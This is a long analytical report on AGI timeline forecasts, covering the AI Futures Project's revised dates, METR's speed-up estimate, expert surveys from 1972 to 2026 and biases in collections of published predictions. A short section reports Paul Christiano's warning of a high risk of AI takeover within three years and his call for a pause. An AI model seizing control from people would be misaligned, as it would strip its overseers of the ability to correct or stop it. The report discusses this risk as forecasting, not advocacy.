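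Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the group had estimated in August that overall progress was slower than in the story.

The authors then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated implied late 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster they worked implied mid-2028. The authors also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The median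 was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which suggests slower growth.

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That second forecast covers about 14 months, and the more confident authors are predicting AI that exceeds human level.

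The weakest part is the filtering. Keeping only the simulations that match new evidence is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but if the evidence had less than a 4% chance under the model, the remaining simulations are unusual runs with extreme settings, and the model itself may be wrong. The authors agree that it was wrong somewhere but reached no firm conclusion about where. The evidence also comes largely from one company, through METR's estimate, employees' reports and Anthropic's own graph. If METR's figure should have been nearer 1.3, much of the change would disappear.

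The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He also points out that with exponential growth, a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a great deal. The group's record supports this, since Kokotajlo's dates moved by years in each direction between early 2025 and late 2026.

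### Forecasts of takeover

METR's estimate also led Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, to speak publicly in November 2026. Forbes Australia quoted him as telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Mowshowitz, he said in an interview that month that a takeover could happen within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

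Christiano was forecasting the risk of an AI takeover within three years, which is different from predicting AGI within three years. A takeover requires AI capable of one, so the chance of such AI must be at least as large as the chance of a takeover. If somebody thought a 20% risk was "high", their statement would imply at least a 20% chance of such AI within three years, but not the 50% chance needed to endorse a prediction that it would arrive by then.

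Christiano's statement about risk doesn't establish that he thinks human-level AI is likely within three years, though he may well think so, since he also expects very rapid progress very soon. A low estimate of takeover risk wouldn't establish that someone thinks AGI is far off either, because they could be nearly certain that it will arrive next year and still think a takeover very unlikely.

### Researchers who expect it later

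Many people in the field have given later dates or none. At the Prague conference where Goertzel said "less than ten years", Tomas Mikolov guessed 50 years, Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs said between 20 and 2,000, and John Langford of Microsoft offered "Maybe 20". They gave these answers almost entirely for fun, but Langford had also said more seriously that human-level AI would come in his lifetime if he was lucky. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted, "without much confidence", that AGI was five to 20 years away. In 2026 Yann LeCun still thought that researchers would at best be on a good path in five years.

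In late 2025, Redwood Research made the most detailed case against an early date, giving Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It argued mainly that progress would have to far exceed several trends. On METR's trend, AI at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time, but to reach "powerful AI" by March 2027, AI would already need to be automating research engineering completely.

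Redwood's author considered several ways in which progress might beat the trend. AI might speed up AI research, but the author expected a large speed-up only at a higher level of ability. A breakthrough might also beat the trend, but breakthroughs that big seem to happen about once every ten years. The author was more sympathetic to the argument that AI had gone from almost useless to decent at independent programming in 18 months, and might master it in another 18.

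METR's estimate of November 2026 weakens the first of these replies, because AI seems to have sped up research sooner than most forecasters expected. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic's date is right. Redwood's author was not sceptical of short horizons in general, and in the same article called AI at least as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

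Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

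The point about organisations is mainly about what happens after capable AI arrives, so it doesn't contradict a forecast of arrival unless the forecaster defines AGI by its economic effects. The chasm challenges these forecasts more directly. The AI Futures Project's methods start from coding and AI research, where a computer can often check the work. If progress there doesn't carry over to tasks such as managing people or judging a novel, human-level AI could arrive years after coding is fully automated. AI that is good at research might close that gap itself, but nobody has shown that it would.

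In a spring 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a large panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a much later date. The panel's median for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). The panel was forecasting AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. This is a harder target than matching an average adult's abilities, but not obviously harder than Anthropic's target, so different definitions can't explain the whole gap of more than 20 years.

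Lee compares this with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ends a list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich isn't an AI researcher, but the example shows how a short-horizon forecast can become impossible to score. In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AGI when it arrived. Without a definition, a forecaster can also claim success too early.

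### Money and inside knowledge

The people who predict the earliest dates often stand to gain from their predictions. Voss and Goertzel ran companies that needed backers, and the large laboratories need far more money than those companies did. OpenAI's founders used the claim that AGI could happen within ten years to win over donors and investors. But the same people see unpublished results and unreleased models, so they may know something that others don't.

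Legg chose his date about ten years before DeepMind existed, so financial interest can't explain the original choice, though it might have discouraged him from changing it. The heads of AGI companies would tend to predict short timelines even if none of them exaggerated, because someone who thinks AGI is five years away has more reason to start an AGI company than someone who thinks it is fifty years away.

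Inside knowledge hasn't always made forecasts accurate. Voss knew his company's unpublished results in 2006, but its projection still failed. He had no way to tell how much work remained, because nobody had built anything like an AGI. Today's laboratories have better grounds for predicting their next model, which may already exist in an unfinished form, than for predicting one five years away.

METR's work at Anthropic gives an outside organisation's view of internal progress. Mowshowitz asks why so many people needed METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. These people had presumably discounted the companies' claims as marketing. METR's estimate suggests they discounted them too much, at least for Anthropic.

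Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared different groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

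If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. The factor may well not apply, because Todd was scoring near-term progress, and a company can predict its next few models well and still be wrong about how many more it needs to reach AGI.

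## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972–2026

Surveys are better evidence of how many researchers share a prediction than quotations from the heads of a few AI companies, because surveys also reach people who would never have published one.

Surveys can mislead too. A poll at a conference on general AI will mostly reach people who believe in it, and people who find the question silly may not reply. "Human level" might mean passing a school exam or doing every job in the economy. Someone who gives a single date may mean the year when success becomes likely or the first year when it is possible. All of these problems have occurred in real surveys, and in one survey, changing the question changed the answer by 69 years.

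### The 1972 poll

The earliest known survey on human-level AI appeared in Nature in February 1973. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie, to whom John McCarthy had written about "five hundred years", reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field" (Michie, 1973). He gave few details, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents estimated the number of years before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", which is very close to this report's definition of human-level AI.

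There seem to have been only five possible answers, and Michie showed the results as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, took these numbers from it:

| Answer | People | Share of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 17 | 27% |
| 50 years | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 years | 25 | 40% |

Müller and Bostrom labelled the numbers as percentages, but they are almost certainly counts, because they add up to 62 and 1% of 67 people is less than one person. AI Impacts counts 63 answers rather than 62. Muehlhauser used a table of the same poll from Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, and puts 27% at 20 years or less, 32% at 20 to 50 years and 42% at more than 50. The readings differ by one or two people in the first group.

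Nobody in the poll expected human-level AI in five years, and one person expected it in ten. This is the most direct evidence of how common short-horizon forecasts were in the field's early decades. It is much better evidence that they were rare than that nobody made them. If one researcher in twenty had held the five-year view, a random sample of 62 would have missed all of them only about 4% of the time (0.95^62). If one in a hundred had held it, the sample would have missed them more than half the time. The respondents were probably not a random sample, which further weakens the poll as evidence that nobody held the view.

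In 1972, some of the dates the founders had predicted had not yet passed. Respondents who agreed with Herbert Simon that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1980 should have answered "10 years", but at most one did. The timetable that Life had attributed to Marvin Minsky less than two years earlier had just as little support.

AI Impacts writes in its list of findings from the poll that "almost all" participants predicted human-level systems would take more than 20 years. That is wrong, since more than a quarter answered 20 years or less. It also conflicts with the opening of the same page, which describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Almost all participants did predict that it would take more than ten years.

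The median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts notes that this is longer than the median in almost all later surveys, which is surprising if early researchers were so optimistic. But the comparison is unreliable because respondents had only five options, and somebody who expected success in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. If the 19 people who answered "50 years" had estimates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 40. Either way, about 60% of the respondents were too optimistic, because they expected human-level AI within fifty years and it had not arrived by 2022.

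Muehlhauser observes that the respondents don't seem to have given confidence levels. Someone who answered "20 years" may have thought success by then was nearly certain, or only that 20 years was slightly more likely than the other answers. Some of the 67 respondents worked only "close to" the field. The poll also came 16 years after the Dartmouth project, when the early optimism had started to fade, so it can't show what researchers expected in 1960.

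Michie cautioned that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, and that it was only possible to record samples of subjective opinion. He wrote that complete "working models" "now seem not very far off", meaning primitive laboratory systems that could do seven things, such as make plans, recover when a plan failed and learn from past successes. Each ability already existed in some experimental program, though researchers understood the most interesting one, generalising from examples, least well. The phrase "not very far off" could easily be mistaken for a short-horizon forecast of human-level AI, but Michie left the time needed to bring such systems up to near-human performance as "a topic for separate consideration".

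Firschein and colleagues were also cautious, describing machines that same year as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They also surveyed AI experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel typically answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. The experts predicted dates for prototypes and commercial versions of possible AI products. The two studies appeared close together, and one collection of old forecasts accidentally lists the 1972 poll twice, once under Michie and once under Firschein.

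### Polls from 2005 to 2013

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. The expert-systems boom fell entirely within that gap, so no poll can test his view that the excitement of the 1980s was about narrow products. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, which lists polls from 1972 to 2014, gives a median estimate of 2085 for the 2005 poll but says many of the participants were probably not AI experts.

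In 2006 Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, every living participant in the original project and a group of graduate students. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of 123 voters, 6 chose "within 10 years", 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years and 50 chose "never".

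The word "earliest" makes this a question about what is possible, so someone who thought success was likely in 2050 but just possible by 2015 should have answered "within 10 years". If people read the question carefully, at most 5% thought human-level AI was likely within ten years. Peter Voss, who said that year that he was convinced it would take less than ten years, would have been in a very small minority in that room. However, some people may have chosen "never" because the phrase "every other aspect" set a demanding target.

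The small community that had revived the goal of general AI was the most optimistic group one could reasonably poll in those years. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on general AI, for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). According to Müller and Bostrom, 21 people filled in non-anonymous paper forms, and nobody recorded how many declined. The respondents gave even odds of a machine passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

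*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives 2020 as the year by which the AGI-09 group saw a 10% chance of human-level AI. That was eleven years away, so even these enthusiasts thought success within ten years unlikely. Individuals may well have disagreed, since Baum and colleagues found strong differences about timing. They concluded that human-level AI "in the near term" deserved serious consideration. Most of their experts expected it in the coming decades, though "near term" could suggest something much sooner.

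The experts also doubted that massive research funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches. They apparently expected less from funding than their colleague Ben Goertzel, who helped run the survey and had predicted AGI within ten years if the money was ample.

Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled another gathering with many of the same people, the Winter Intelligence Conference. The 35 who answered gave a median of 2050 for even odds. Müller and Bostrom then ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013, for which they approached four groups:

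| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 |

"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The typical respondent gave this about a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within about 27.

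The response rates are a serious weakness. Attendees of the general-AI conferences, who knew the organisers and cared about the topic, replied far more often than anyone else and made up over 40% of the sample. Their median was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists the combined figures, including 2040, beside the most-cited authors, which makes the field's leading researchers look ten years more optimistic than they were.

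The first group's median estimate is more surprising, because it was only eight years later than that of the people trying to build general AI. The group's members were mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI would be easy, and Hubert Dreyfus had given a keynote at their conference. Perhaps the two groups disagreed less about dates than one would expect from their arguments, or perhaps the strongest sceptics were among the half who didn't reply.

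### Three large surveys by AI Impacts

All these polls were small, and several relied on people who had chosen to attend a particular conference. AI Impacts instead wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) describes the 2023 survey as the largest known survey of AI researchers up to then. It also reports that most of the groups of researchers it compared responded at similar rates.

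Their main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This target is far above an average adult's abilities. Respondents were to consider only whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would use them.

The combined forecast gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which may explain much of the 13-year shift. The 2023 survey also included authors from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to the others', so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift.

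The 2023 respondents gave a date for all tasks together that was 14 years earlier than the 2016 date, but they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys.

### A 10% chance by 2027

The 2023 forecast also gave machines a 10% chance of beating people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years away. A headline writer who left out the 10% could misleadingly report that thousands of AI researchers predicted superhuman AI within four years.

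A researcher can give an early date a real chance and still expect a late one. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" expressed the same kind of uncertainty, without probabilities.

The 10% is also not the share of researchers who expected such machines by 2027. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how that person's probability rose over time, and then averaged the curves. If Pᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to success by year t, and n people answered, the combined forecast is

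P(t) = (P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)) / n.

An average of 10% could mean that everyone gave 10%, or that one respondent in ten was certain and the rest thought it impossible. At most 20% of respondents could have given this target at least a 50% chance by 2027, because 20% of them answering 50% would bring the average to 10% even if everyone else answered zero. At least four in five therefore did not endorse a date of 2027, in the sense of giving the target at least even odds by then.

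A smooth curve through 10% at four years and 50% at 24 years passes through about 25% at ten years. By the same reasoning, at most about half of the respondents gave success within ten years a chance of 50% or more. The share could reach half only if all of those people gave exactly 50% and everyone else gave zero, so the real figure was probably well below that.

This limit applies to machines that beat everyone at everything. More researchers might have expected a machine with ordinary adult abilities within ten years, but AI Impacts didn't ask about that. The "powerful AI" that Anthropic forecast by early 2027 falls somewhere between the two, and most AI researchers in 2023 would probably have thought that date too early.

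### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, and even odds that they could do every occupation by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

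Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations started by estimating when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and by naming a job they thought would be among the last to go. That may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which makes their answers conditional forecasts. Someone who feared a large war, for instance, might have given a later date without that assumption.

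The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The groups were random halves of the same population, so the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question.

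These results suggest that many researchers had no settled date and worked one out when asked. The 2047 figure should therefore not be treated as the field's considered opinion. The drop in the estimate between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable evidence, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions both times. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

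The abbreviation HLMI, for "high-level machine intelligence", causes further confusion because Müller and Bostrom used it for a much easier target than AI Impacts did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, reports the AI Impacts dates but gives Müller and Bostrom's definition, "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The researchers who said 2047 were thinking about machines that do everything better and more cheaply than humans. They might have given an earlier date for the easier target.

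### How far away the date has been

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever one asks. The surveys fit this only some of the time:

| Survey | People | Median or even-odds date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | About 62 | 2022 | 50 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
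| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys asked about targets too different for the table to show a clean trend. But the typical answer was always much more than ten years, even among attendees at a conference on general AI. A researcher who publicly predicted "five to seven years" at the time of any of these surveys was disagreeing with most colleagues.

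### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 survey is now three years old, and the jump between 2022 and 2023 shows how quickly such results can go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert in 2025 expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is about AI's effect on society, and AI could have such an effect without reaching human level.

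The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. The following year, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 had expected this to be among the last of the 39 tasks they considered that AI would manage. The result makes their dates for human-level AI harder to rely on, but it doesn't prove those dates were too late, because mathematics is only one skill and is unusually easy to check.

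The median date for AGI in the institute's spring 2026 study was 2050. If the median panellist gave even odds of AGI by 2050, fewer than half can have given even odds by 2036. The actual share could be 10% or 40%, since either is consistent with that median. The share among researchers alone may be higher, because the panel also included skilled forecasters who are not AI researchers, and such people underestimated progress more than AI experts did in Benjamin Todd's comparison. The study also came before METR's November 2026 estimate, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

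Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events, did reach the five-to-seven-year range. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, about six years away. Since forecasters don't have to be AI researchers, this median does not measure what AI researchers think.

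## Collections of published forecasts and what they leave out

Because there were so few surveys before 2005, the evidence for most of the field's history consists of statements that people chose to publish. The best-known collection of these statements supports the claim that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, rather than always five.

This is the collection of 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Singularity Institute, a group worried about the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 with dates, which Stuart Armstrong had reduced to single years by these rules:

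- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the entry combined several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, since the list had about as many of one as of the other.

Some phrases required a judgement call. "Within thirty years" means fifteen years if read as a range, but thirty if read as an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released the spreadsheet and encouraged readers to choose their own dates, using criteria they had fixed beforehand. He noted that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

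The midpoint rule can produce odd figures that were not in the original forecasts. It would turn John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into 252 years, and it turns the "three to eight years" that Life attributed to Marvin Minsky into 1975, five years after the article.

### Sixteen to twenty-five years

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 forecasts as expert, and 21 of these (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 forecasts they classed as non-expert (39%). This was the most common range, but nearly two-thirds of all the forecasts fell outside it, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. The claim that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away therefore exaggerates the findings of even the study that supports it.

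Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for the cluster. A forecaster who says twenty years gets credit for working on something that will matter, and will probably have retired before anyone can check. They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts (22%) fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which doesn't support the law.

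Armstrong and Sotala's text does not say how many forecasts had horizons of ten years or less, but their figures set an upper limit for those made before 2002. Any such forecast had failed by 2012, and they counted only 15 failed forecasts of any length. Because the failed forecasts clustered around 16 to 25 years, the short ones must have numbered fewer than 15. The count covers half a century and includes forecasts by journalists and futurists as well as researchers.

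More recent forecasts could add to the total. One of the paper's examples of a timeline prediction is the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's 2011 forecast that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade.

### The "expert" column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained after they had published. The spreadsheet didn't record whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts had the label "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken these for forecasts by experts. Sotala suggested this explanation, and both men agreed that the finding was a mistake.

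"Expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's bare opinion or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were. I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks were in both groups because each had more than one entry.

Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article, was classed as an expert. His entry is presumably the forecast he attributed to Minsky, since Armstrong and Sotala cite the article as an example of AI being "just around the corner". If so, one of the 62 expert forecasts, with a horizon of about five years, is a disputed quotation listed under a reporter's name.

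Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, so the labels partly reflect expertise, but they are too unreliable to show that experts and non-experts forecast alike. The labeling errors don't affect the combined figure of 34 out of 95 forecasts (36%) that put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away.

### A smaller collection with two dates

AI Impacts later cut the collection to 65 entries, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some forecasts the original searchers had missed.

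AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates. The "likely by" date is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI will probably exist. The "unlikely before" date is the latest year at which a statement implies that it probably won't exist yet. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only an "unlikely before" date of 2080. The median was 2037 for "likely by" and 2033 for "unlikely before", compared with 2030 for Armstrong's single date.

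This system includes doubters, which is an improvement. But a "likely by" date can be much later than the date the person expects. For example, someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a date of 3000.

The revised collection gives a better idea of how many forecasts were short. In the follow-up to Grace's correction, Armstrong sorted them by horizon, and his percentages fit a total of 58 forecasts, 21 of them at 10 to 25 years. AI Impacts puts the median horizon at 30 years, so about 29 of the 58 must have been 30 years or longer. That leaves about eight for everything under ten years and everything between 25 and 30. At most about one published forecast in seven, then, had a horizon under ten years. (A forecast of exactly ten years probably counts in the larger group.)

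AI Impacts found that six forecasts from before 1980 all had horizons below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, or (1/2)^6. This supports the view that the founders who published dates were more optimistic than later forecasters. It is weaker evidence about their colleagues, since the 1972 poll reached about ten times as many people and found no such optimism.

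Forecasts also differed widely by type of researcher. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median "likely by" date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers had made their forecasts earlier, but 18 years is a large gap between forecasts of the same technology. A collection with many AGI researchers will make the whole field look more optimistic than it is.

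AI Impacts then compared the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the others gave about the same. The survey dates ranged from two years earlier than the public statements to 23 years later. AI Impacts summarises the difference as roughly a decade, and elsewhere as less than a decade. The comparison was rough, but it suggests that published forecasts exaggerate a group's optimism only moderately. A difference of a decade could make a typical answer of thirty years look like twenty, but it is too small to make a group that expects fifty years appear to expect five.

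### Does the date keep moving?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away "regardless of when asked". Such a fixed distance would mean that forecasters don't learn from the passing of time. The paper acknowledges that the evidence comes from a limited dataset. The word "asked" is also misleading, because many people in the collection volunteered their forecasts, and answers in actual surveys have varied much more.

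AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found some support for the idea that the predicted date of human-level AI moves later as time passes. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put it a similar number of years away, and that number correlated only weakly (0.13) with the year of the forecast. But most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of each other, so they can't show much about seventy years of AI research.

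Even if the distance were constant, that wouldn't prove the forecasters were careless. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance h of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is

(1 − h)^t.

If h is 3.4%, this falls to 50% at twenty years. The same person, asked again ten years later, would again say twenty years and be consistent. The assumption that h never changes is weak, since a decade of progress or failure ought to alter it.

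### Why failed forecasts look short

Armstrong and Sotala thought the failed forecasts closely resembled the whole collection, and concluded that recent forecasters might be repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts objected that failed forecasts are a biased sample, because forecasts with short timelines fail sooner.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predict human-level AI in ten years, ten others predict it in twenty, and another ten predict it in thirty. Opinion never changes, and no such machine appears. By the end of 2010, these forecasts have failed:

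| Year of forecast | Ten-year | Twenty-year | Thirty-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1990 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All failed | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All made | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Only a third of the 120 forecasts were for ten years, but ten-year forecasts make up half of the 60 that have failed. Someone who collected only failed forecasts would think ten years was the most common prediction, when it was no more common than thirty. This distortion disappears by 2040, when the last of the thirty-year forecasts has also failed.

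The example also shows why Armstrong and Sotala's inference doesn't follow. If forecasters never change, the failed forecasts should have shorter timelines than the full set. The two could match here only if the people of 2010 forecast quite differently from their predecessors, for instance if sixty said ten years, thirty said twenty, and nobody said thirty. A close resemblance would therefore suggest that recent forecasters had changed. But with only 15 failed forecasts, the resemblance is too rough to prove much either way, and the direct comparison of forecasts before and after 2000 is better evidence.

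### A few circles of people

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser lists the remaining 29 as "other", but that number should almost certainly be 19. With 29, the total is 75, and he writes that the first three groups make up about 70% of the collection, which matches 46 out of 65 (71%).

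The groups were connected to the people who built the collection. Wang and Potter were working for MIRI, which created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI founder, had been active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. Kruel's interviewees included a mathematician and a historian, so even that group isn't a sample of AI researchers.

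The collection has a large gap in the middle, with only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. The collection omits the range McCarthy published in 1977. Three forecasts are too few to show what researchers "always" predicted, let alone what they predicted during the expert-systems boom.

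The collection is more useful for finding out whether anyone *ever* made a short-term forecast. Someone would still need to check the original sources, because the searchers compiled much of the collection without them.

To learn how often researchers held short-horizon views, one would also need to know how likely people with different views were to publish them. Suppose a share p of researchers expect human-level AI within ten years, and a fraction a of them publish a forecast, compared with a fraction b of everyone else. The short-horizon share of published forecasts is then

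p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If 5% of researchers expect human-level AI within five to seven years, and half of them publish forecasts but only 5% of other researchers do, about 34% of published forecasts will predict it that soon. These numbers are invented and probably too extreme, given the moderate gap between statements and surveys, but we can't work out how often each group really publishes from a collection of quotations.

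Published forecasts probably skew toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to publish views they think others don't share, and that human-level AI expected in ten years worries people more than human-level AI expected in a hundred. People who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to enter the field.

Compilers can add their own bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. *AI timeline predictions* explains that people who said AI was impossible are missing from the dated forecasts because they gave no year to plot. Such claims were common in the early days of computing, so the graph makes that period look more optimistic than it was.

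### Newer trackers

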